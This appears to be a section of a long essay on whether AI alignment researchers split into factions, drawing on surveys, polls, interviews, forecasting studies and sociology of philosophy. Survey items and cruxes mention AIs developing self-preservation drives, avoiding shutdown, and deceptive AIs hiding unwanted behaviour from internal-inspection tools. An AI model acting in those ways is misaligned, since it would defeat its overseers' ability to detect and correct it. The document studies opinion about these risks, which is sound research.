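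Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher P(doom), but the correlation was only −0.25, which means timelines accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in P(doom). With 59 people, the margin of error on the correlation runs from about −0.5 to just above zero, so we can't be confident that the two are related.

Timelines were also related to what attendees wanted to fund. Those who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more resources put into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later tended to want fewer. This may reflect a real link between beliefs about timelines and beliefs about threats, but the question was about how to change the current allocation, so someone could think misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still think enough people are working on it. Most attendees (43 of 59) wanted more work on the threat of people using AI to seize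 power.

The commenter who complained that most attendees came from a single circle also objected to the reading list, where prominent members of that circle argued for more work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. One attendee thought about half of the five outside clusters Ngo had listed were decently represented.

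Who attended the conference affects the correlation as well as the averages. Height matters a lot in basketball generally, but much less among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, a conference on existential risk attracts few people who expect AGI in 2100 and see almost no danger. Half of the attendees gave AGI an even chance of arriving by some year between 2031 and 2036. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which covered 2,778 published researchers and used a somewhat different definition, the middle half of the answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. A survey that included both populations would probably find a stronger correlation between timelines and P(doom). That correlation would mostly reflect the difference between people who work on existential risk and people who don't, and would be weak evidence of factions among those who do.

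### Seventeen interviews

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* covered most of the main points of disagreement. Seven of the 17 people interviewed at least partly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two rejected it. Four thought a very fast takeoff was likely, and one thought it unlikely. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, while four expected something quite different. Three people named campaigning for a pause as one of the field's mistakes, and one supported a pause.

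Seven of the 17 researchers appear in the count for belief in an AI takeover. The interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone and warns that the other ten did not necessarily disagree, so 41% is not a reliable estimate of the share who hold this belief. The count on takeoff speed includes only five people, so any correlation between views on takeoff speed and another belief would depend on five people at most.

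The interviews are more useful for finding unusual combinations of beliefs. Alex Turner thinks that if an AI ever takes over, it will be because a human asked it to. He would like AI to develop more slowly, but opposes proposals for a pause because he considers the technical threat models behind them baseless. He doesn't fit well into either of Tegmark's two camps. Adam Gleave argues that even an AI about as capable as he is could pose a serious risk to humanity if it could run many cheap copies of itself. But he isn't very convinced by the long, abstract style of argument that made such scenarios famous. Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the field had relied on such arguments too much.

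The sample probably made factions look less distinct than they are. The interviewer looked for a variety of opinions, and people with unusual combinations of beliefs fill the gaps between camps. The interviewer also approached several MIRI staff, but nobody from MIRI or with similar views took part. Nearly every map treats MIRI as a distinct group, so its absence removed the most likely cluster.

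### How well insiders know their colleagues' beliefs

Most maps of the field depend on one insider's impression of what colleagues think. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) gives some idea of how reliable such impressions are. About 125 alignment researchers answered questions in the form "I think X", and then in the form "I think the alignment community believes X". This let AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, compare what researchers believed with what their colleagues thought they believed.

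The researchers were good at predicting which methods their colleagues found promising. They correctly expected the most enthusiasm for evaluations and for work on models' internals, and the least for theoretical approaches. But they were wrong about several broader beliefs:

- They thought most colleagues expected AGI within five years, when most did not.
- They thought colleagues saw advancing capabilities and doing alignment research as incompatible, when most did not.
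- They underestimated how optimistic colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI.

All three mistakes made the field look gloomier or more divided than it was. This may be because researchers can see each other's methods in published papers, but learn about beliefs mainly from the people who talk about them most. Someone who expects disaster in three years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects little to happen for 20 years. An insider's map could therefore describe a vocal group accurately but exaggerate its size.

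The survey's respondents may not represent the field. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. If they were more relaxed than the field as a whole, some of the predictions that looked wrong may have been right about everybody else. Someone could also misjudge the average opinion and still group researchers correctly. But the results are a good reason to check a map against data, even if the person who drew it knows everyone on it.

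More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Most also disagreed that alignment research with some chance of advancing capabilities should be off limits. Since both were majority views, some researchers must have held both. The views are consistent, but any map that puts opponents of the race on one side and people willing to risk advancing capabilities on the other has no clear place for these researchers.

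AE Studio could also predict researchers' positions from personality and moral questionnaires better than chance. The best single predictor of support for a pause was how much a person valued liberty. People may therefore agree about a pause partly because they have similar values, even if they disagree about the technology. AE Studio has released the anonymised answers, so anyone can look for groups of researchers who agree on many questions.

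### Correlated beliefs are not groups of people

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that experts cluster into two viewpoints. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

In Field's account, people who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future AIs will have no goals of their own, and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to believe that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

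Field found these viewpoints by drawing a network that linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. This method groups statements rather than people. A correlation of 0.25 is also quite low, the same size as the one between timelines and P(doom) at the Summit. The network would look the same even if many people agreed with some statements from each viewpoint.

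In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% probably agreed with both statements, assuming the same people answered both questions. A danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but the two statements belong to opposite viewpoints, so people who agreed with both don't fit neatly into either.

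Beliefs about technology do correlate with beliefs about policy. Those who wanted developers to build AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI 3.4 on average, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI rated it 1.8. This is the first of the two patterns that factions would produce, but the survey covered AI experts in general. They may mostly disagree about whether there is a serious problem, and few alignment researchers dispute that there is one.

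Field also compared the average answers of safety researchers, academics and people in industry:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
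| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers stand out on the first three statements, but they differ from the others by only about a third of a point on self-preservation, which is central to the "agent" viewpoint.

There were probably just seven safety researchers. All nine of their averages, including four that aren't in the table, are whole numbers divided by seven. For example, 1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7. That would be very unlikely with eight or ten people. Fourteen would also fit, but safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, which is too few for 14. In a group of seven, one person answering 5 instead of 1 would raise the average by 0.57. Most of them had also come through the same fellowship programme in Cambridge, so we can learn very little from them about divisions within the field.

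Finding groups of people requires a different method. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community* (Rafe, 2026) applies latent class analysis to the answers of 5,255 survey respondents. This method assumes that people belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. Researchers fit models with different numbers of groups and compare how well they explain the data.

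Rafe settled on four groups. In the most worried group, 79% distrusted AI and 67% wanted more regulation. A second group took AI's risks seriously but was less alarmed. A third was the most trusting and excited, and people in the fourth often said they weren't sure.

These respondents weren't alignment researchers, so Rafe's groups don't show what factions the field has. Someone could apply the same method to alignment researchers, but they would have to interpret the result carefully, since three of Rafe's four groups differ mainly in how worried they are. A statistical method can divide a smooth range of worry into three groups, much as a clothing company divides bodies into small, medium and large. Groups that combined beliefs in different ways would be better evidence of factions than groups that differed mainly in worry. For example, one group might fear a sudden takeover and trust governments,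 while another might fear slow disempowerment and trust nobody.

### The polls of July 2026

In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to rate 15 statements about alignment. They hoped to map where the field agrees and disagrees, and promised a report comparing the readers with a panel of 14 researchers. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, has since published that report as *what is the alignment community thinking*.

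The report gives the average answer and the spread for each statement, based on 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement. It doesn't give correlations between statements or sort voters into groups. Of the votes, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their internals, while the panel was more evenly split. The report doesn't show whether the people who agreed also gave similar answers to other questions.

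The most divisive statement among forum readers was that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Votes on a scale from −5 to +5 had a standard deviation, another measure of spread, of 3.1. It would be about 3.2 if votes were spread evenly over all 11 points, and 3 if half the voters chose −3 and the other half +3, so you can't tell from the figure alone whether there were two camps or none. CaML plotted the votes and saw "two opposing camps", but thought some of the disagreement came from the word "neglected". Some voters compared the attention this suffering gets with the amount of suffering, and others compared it with how much attention most people pay to it.

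This problem affected other questions too. One reader declined to vote because his answers could have ranged from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on the definitions. Another changed an answer considerably after learning what the question meant. A chart of such answers can show two camps that disagree only about what a question means.

The panel wasn't a cross-section of the field either. A commenter counted about five members who work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and another who focuses on the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The panel leaned towards the view that work to prevent such suffering is worth more at the margin than work on existential risk, while forum readers leaned against it. This may be a real difference between camps, but it appeared because CaML happened to recruit many people from one of them.

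### What kind of belief divides people

Factions could form around differences in values, predictions, or ideas of how AI works. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined which of these separates optimists from pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many well-known people in AI. They used language models to break the guests' arguments from 2018 to March 2026 into premises, including unstated ones. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these reconstructions, and both accepted 196 of them without reservation.

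Eighty-seven arguments reached an optimistic conclusion about existential risk, and 106 reached a pessimistic one. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. They then separated root disagreements, which would remain if the two people settled everything else, from those that followed from one.

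| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts, and the rest were about values or definitions. Values caused fewer disagreements than their share of the premises would suggest. They appeared to matter more in the guests' arguments about AI companions, where some people denied that a relationship with a machine could be good even if it made users less lonely.

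LeCun and Yampolskiy are at opposite ends of the range of P(doom), but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace their disagreement to three questions. The first is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third is whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to each new technology applies to a disaster that nobody survives. Four further disagreements follow from the first question.

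Beliefs may plausibly correlate because some follow from others. If a person's view of takeoff determines four of their other views, people who agree about takeoff will tend to agree about those four too, even if they have never met. Factions could then form through reasoning alone, and a strong enough argument about takeoff might break them up.

But people on the same side of this debate often had different reasons for being there. When Koçak and colleagues grouped arguments that relied on the same causal mechanism, they found 70 mechanisms in the debate over existential risk, though how finely to divide mechanisms is partly a matter of judgement. The main one among pessimists, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans, appeared in only 14 arguments. The main one among optimists, that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near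 term, appeared in 10.

The evidence comes from public statements by podcast guests, many of whom don't work on alignment. The 9,182 pairs come from just 193 conclusions, so they are much less informative than 9,182 separate debates would be. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated their margins of error, and the pattern in the table remained.

### Two groups that argued for eight weeks

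The Forecasting Research Institute instead put people who disagreed in touch with each other. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff of the foundation that paid for the study.

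The participants read, made forecasts and argued for eight weeks. Over that time, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some people in the concerned group who became less worried said this was because the public and policymakers had begun to pay attention to AI risk, not because of anything the sceptics had told them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger tournament in which specialists and superforecasters shared their best arguments for four months and also failed to change each other's minds much.

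The institute chose people who strongly disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't show that beliefs naturally form two clusters. Recruiting 11 jockeys and 11 basketball players would create a similar gap in height. The project does show that such a gap can persist through long discussion between people who understand each other's arguments, as both groups showed by summarising them well.

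Participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Jhrosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

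The sceptics and the concerned group agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of AI causing extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. Much of their disagreement about P(doom) was therefore about timing, and it looked so large partly because the question only covered the years up to 2100.

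A low P(doom) didn't always go with a relaxed view of policy. One sceptic thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. Sorting the participants by P(doom) would separate this sceptic from people who wanted much the same policies.

More general differences in outlook lay behind the forecasts. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. An outlook this general could affect a person's views on takeoff, alignment and governance at once. It might explain why the groups were so stable, but not how many factions there are, since members of each group still disagreed about which dangers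 were most likely. Jhrosenberg and colleagues suggest that future studies look for smaller schools of thought within each group.

One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Jhrosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, though they might also defer to their friends. In either case, people who trust each other would tend to change their minds together. Their beliefs could then stay bunched even if the arguments that first brought them together no longer convinced anyone.

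## How many factions there are and what counts as one

No survey has yet shown how many groups alignment researchers form. The best-known reason to expect between three and six is the "law of small numbers" that Randall Collins proposed in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998). According to this law, an intellectual field producing new ideas has at least two rival schools, usually three or more, and rarely more than six.

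### Lines of teachers and pupils

Collins spent 25 years comparing philosophers in seven communities, including ancient Greece, medieval Islam, India and Japan. He classified 136 philosophers as major, 366 as secondary and 2,152 as minor by how many pages histories of philosophy give them, then traced who had taught, befriended or attacked whom. He defines a school as a line of teachers and pupils that lasts at least two generations of about 33 years each, so a group of people who merely agree with each other doesn't count, whatever its size.

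Collins (2002), in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, traces both limits to competition for attention. Thinkers become known by raising questions to argue about, so they need opponents. When one position dominates, its followers mostly preserve inherited doctrine and produce little new. But an audience can follow only a few positions at a time, and if more schools than that compete, some fail to recruit pupils and die out in the next generation. This nearly happened to Schopenhauer. When he lectured in Berlin in 1820, Hegel had the audience, and people took Schopenhauer's philosophy for a variant of Fichte's. He found a following only in the 1850s and 1860s, after a reaction against Hegel had made room for him.

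Jobs and money also affect the number of schools. When the German research university created new posts around 1800, the Idealist philosophers who had led the reform soon split into rival schools, because the posts could support several. Schools that are losing support tend to merge. As India's Buddhist monasteries declined, their last great thinkers combined old rival positions into one, while the victorious Hindus split into separate schools.

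Anthony Quinton, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in 1999, thought both limits were well chosen, because a philosopher developing his own ideas can keep up with only two or three rival positions. But he suspected that the number six came from the traditional lists of six classical schools in both Indian and Chinese philosophy. He usually saw no more than three schools in any one country or language in modern Western philosophy. He also thought Collins had to stretch his ranking to find two major figures in every generation, for example by including Anaximander, from whom only one sentence survives.

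Collins took his data from histories by twentieth-century professional philosophers, and Fuller (2000), in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, thinks he accepted their tidied-up version of the past too readily. Historians have to fit many people into a readable number of schools, so some of the regularity Collins found may come from them. Similarly, the number of camps on a map of AI may depend on how many its readers can remember.

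Even if Collins's law is right, it can't predict how many camps alignment should have today, because he counts only lines that survive for more than 30 years and accepts that many more groups may compete in the meantime. He also treats modern natural science as a partial exception, because scientists tend to settle a dispute and move on to the next one. If alignment turns out to be that kind of science, experiments could settle its oldest disputes before another generation takes sides.

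### No camp is old enough yet

Yudkowsky published his first technical agenda, on "Creating Friendly AI", in 2001. Two generations will not have passed until 2067, so no alignment camp can yet meet Collins's standard for a school. But we can check whether each camp has what a school needs: founding texts, younger people who carry on the work, organisations that support them, and rivals to argue with.

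*A genealogy of AI safety* covers part of the history in a dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026. Its compiler searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones, so the dates are more useful than the number of events per year.

| Candidate | Founding texts | Next generation | Organisations | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-alignment pessimists | Yudkowsky's 2001 agenda, *AGI Ruin* | Soares, but few new technical researchers | MIRI | Empiricists, and the circle around Open Philanthropy |
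| Prosaic empiricists | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences | Many, mostly in companies | Anthropic, Redwood Research, other companies' safety teams | Pessimists |
| Structural risk | *What failure looks like*, Critch's 2021 story, *Gradual Disempowerment* | A few co-authors | Small and scattered | People who think aligning each system is enough |
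| Campaigners for a halt | The 2023 pause letter, the 2025 superintelligence statement | Too early to tell | Pause AI, ControlAI, Stop AI | AI companies and supporters of racing |

The pessimists have the longest history, which Justen traces back to around 1995 and a mailing list called the Extropians, where a teenage Yudkowsky argued for reaching superintelligence as fast as possible. Their old rival is the circle around Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the foundation Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky published a sharp criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and the foundation made AI risk an official focus in 2016. The two groups have been quarrelling ever since.

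The pessimists are weakest at recruiting people to their research. MIRI turned to the mathematics of idealised agents in 2013, but events in that line of work become less frequent after 2021, and in 2024 MIRI moved from research to communications and policy. A campaign can spread the conclusion that AI will kill us without training anyone to develop the theory behind it. Critch once worked at MIRI and later helped start the structural risk camp. Collins finds that many schools have breaks like this because ambitious newcomers have to distinguish themselves from their teachers.

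The empiricists have nearly the opposite problem, because many newer researchers work on their technique but may not share their beliefs. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025 that match its search terms for learning from human feedback and related methods. Developers now use these methods on every commercial language model, and most people who write about them need not share the worries that led Christiano and Leike to work on the idea in 2017.

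The structural risk camp has a clear opponent and texts that build on each other, but so far its continuity comes more from ideas than from a succession of people. The campaigners have organisations and opponents, but they mainly pass on a demand to recruits, and a government could end the camp by granting it.

The link between teacher and pupil is also weak in this field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. A doctoral student spends years with one supervisor, whereas a newcomer to alignment can read Yudkowsky, Christiano and their critics on the same forum in an afternoon. This probably makes it easier to mix beliefs from several camps and harder for any camp to remain separate.

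### Four questions, sixteen combinations

If we count combinations of belief instead of schools, the answer depends on how many questions we ask. Take four that have come up repeatedly:

- Will developers probably fail to align much stronger systems?
- Will capabilities jump away from their earlier trend?
- Is a takeover by misaligned AI the main danger?
- Should developers stop trying to build superintelligence? (Slowing down counts as "no".)

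Four yes-or-no questions allow 16 combinations of answers. The table shows those with a well-known proponent. The placements are inferences from public statements, and a question mark means at least one answer is doubtful.

| Alignment fails? | Jump? | Mainly AI takeover? | Stop? | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yudkowsky, Soares |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Leahy |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Krueger (?) |
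| Yes | No | Yes | No | Christiano (?) |
| No | No | Yes | No | Leike |
| No | No | No | No | LeCun, Critch (?) |

LeCun and Critch share a row because neither thinks misaligned AI is the main danger, even though their estimates of P(doom) are near opposite extremes. Critch worries about a different danger, while LeCun doesn't expect a catastrophe. Critch might also want a halt, which would put him in a row of his own.

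Eight people occupy six of the 16 combinations. That might look like a sign that beliefs come in packages, but if we dropped eight people into the combinations at random, they would on average occupy

16 × (1 − (15/16)⁸) ≈ 6.5

of them. The ten empty combinations are therefore no evidence of factions. They aren't evidence against factions either, because these eight people are famous for their distinctive views and aren't a sample of the field. Some of the empty combinations are perfectly reasonable, too. Someone could expect alignment to succeed and still want to stop, because a dictator with an obedient superintelligence might be impossible to remove.

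We can reduce the number of camps by ignoring some of the questions and merging everyone who agrees on the rest.

| Questions kept | Possible camps | Camps with a holder |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 4 | 3 or 4, depending on which two |
| Three | 8 | 4 or 5, depending on which three |
| All four | 16 | 6 |

Keeping only one question always gives two camps, but who is in each camp depends on the question. Krueger is in Yudkowsky's camp and against LeCun on the question about stopping, but in LeCun's camp and against Yudkowsky on the question about the main danger. Keeping two or more questions always gives between three and six camps. A few questions on which these eight people disagree are therefore enough to produce Collins's range, without any schools.

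A single judgement can also change the result. Christiano doubts each current approach, but if three independent approaches each had a 30% chance of working, there would be a 66% chance that at least one works. If he reasons like this, he belongs with Leike. The questions about difficulty and stopping would then divide the eight people in the same way, and keeping those two questions would give two camps instead of three.

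Published maps group people into camps in different ways. Tegmark uses one question, whether to race, and gets two camps. Amadori and colleagues sort people by whether they think superintelligence is coming soon, then divide only those who do by who they think can control it, which gives three doctrines instead of four. Kapoor and colleagues apply both of their questions to everyone and get four quadrants. Aaronson lists eight pairs of beliefs, which allow 256 combinations, but gets two camps by treating each set of eight as a package. Maps with fewer camps usually rely more on the assumption that people who agree on one thing agree on others.

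### The case against two camps

The most familiar two-camp picture of AI's critics separates AI ethics from AI safety. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the two as often opposing camps, and notes that people sometimes treat alignment as a third camp and sometimes as part of either of the others. The count can therefore change from two to three because of how alignment is classified, even if nobody's beliefs change.

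Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that it is a caricature to divide views on AI into two sides, one that cares about bias and inequality and thinks the problems are social, and another that cares about extinction and thinks they are technical. This caricature became prominent after the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause, when other researchers objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing.

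Bristow and colleagues accept that safety and ethics researchers differ, mainly over how likely AI is to escape human control. This affects what each side considers urgent and whether it believes the other is sincere. Their values also tend to differ, with safety researchers more often wanting to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers more often giving priority to those who are already badly off. But both sides worry about competition between companies and weak accountability, and they support many of the same regulations. Many people agree with parts of both positions, or with neither.

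They also think the picture can do damage. Someone with an unexpected mix of views can make one side's arguments credible to the other. If everyone has to join a side, there are fewer such people, and it is easier to dismiss an argument because of who made it. The critics of Tegmark's two camps had a similar fear.

Evidence from publications only partly supports them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations joined people on the same side. Two groups of these sizes would produce about 50% if people chose their co-authors at random, so the separation is real.

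But 51% of these authors had used keywords from both sides, and the 83.1% appears to give little information about them. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' are within their own side. These three percentages fit together exactly if there are only two groups, so the calculation must either leave out the mixed authors or assign each of them to a side. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, which suggests that many people work on both subjects but in separate papers. Keywords also can't show what anyone believes, since a person could write about fairness one year and robustness the next without any view on extinction.

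Grouping people by institution instead of topic may produce a single group. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, treats everyone on the safety side as one community, held together by web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. On this view, Yudkowsky and Leike belong together despite their disagreements because they take part in the same institutions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up the study's warning that members of such a close-knit group may come to think alike, and proposes rules on documentation and public sharing so that outsiders can check the group's claims. A community whose members share jargon and blind spots can still contain several factions.

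### One mapmaker, two lists

Ngo has listed the field's clusters twice, first in *Five clusters of alignment researchers* and again in his 2026 comment about the Summit on Existential Security. If the clusters were stable factions, the two lists should largely agree.

| Earlier list | Closest match in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | MIRI | Same label, with Yudkowsky in both |
| Constellation | The Summit's own circle | Now also includes effective altruism and a second office |
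| Structural risk | Multi-agent or sociopolitical | New label, and Hendrycks is no longer in it |
| Prosaic | Anthropic | A belief about research has given way to an employer |
| Mainstream | Academic machine learning | Similar outlook, now with Hendrycks |
| None | Pause AI | New |

Two labels are still in use, three have plausible successors and one is new. The matches in the middle of the table are approximate. For example, the prosaic cluster's central members included Sutskever, who has never worked at Anthropic, and many people at other companies share the cluster's trust in experiments.

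The first list names 13 central members, but only Yudkowsky and Hendrycks also appear on the second. Yudkowsky stayed in the same cluster, while Hendrycks moved from structural risk to academic machine learning. This doesn't show that Hendrycks's beliefs changed, because in 2026 Ngo named him only as a leading critic of the consensus, and someone can be such a critic in academic machine learning while fearing structural risks. Ngo also thinks only a few people in each cluster are thought leaders. His clusters may therefore consist of a few prominent people with a looser following, and one person's departure could change a cluster a great deal.

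### Employers, funders and offices

Several of Ngo's labels are names of workplaces. This suggests another explanation for the camps, that people come to agree because they work together, share a funder or use the same office.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants tended to say that their colleagues shared their views. One said that an academic who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while company staff said their leaders encouraged such discussions.

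The interviews suggest at least three reasons for the pattern. People may adopt the views of those around them. Believers may leave universities for the companies, in which case the belief came before the job. Company staff may also have better evidence, because they see new models first and have watched earlier doubts prove wrong. Only the first reason would make the camps a product of the workplace. The study can't separate these reasons because it interviewed each person once. It also included only seven current company researchers and nine academics. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

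A person's faction can depend on whether a map sorts people by employer or by belief. Karnofsky was a central member of the Constellation cluster on Ngo's first list, and Justen reports that he joined Anthropic in January 2025. That move put him in a different camp by employer, though his beliefs may not have changed.

Funding could matter in the same way. The circle around Open Philanthropy thinks better of Anthropic than Yudkowsky's circle does, and it also has more ties to the company. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the head of its AI governance grants sat on the company's board until 2024. These ties may have made the circle more favourable to Anthropic, but people also invest in companies they already trust.

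Funders don't seem to determine the camps. Open Philanthropy dominated the field's funding from 2015 until about 2022, yet MIRI and the empiricists argued throughout. Since 2023 much of the new money has come from governments. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists about $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million from another British agency, compared with $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy over its whole history. The dataset records 24 new organisations in 2024, the most in any year. Many are specialist groups of one to five people, and nothing suggests that each has its own worldview, although Collins would expect new sources of money to make room for new schools.

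The workplace explanation also does not easily explain why people who share a workplace disagree. At Anthropic, for example, Coxon resigned over the danger and Leike stayed. Lundberg (2014), in *Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis*, quotes the philosopher Lars Bergström as saying that colleagues in one university department, with much the same education and social background, can hold opposite views. Sociologists such as Collins therefore look at rivalry within a field as well as at people's backgrounds.
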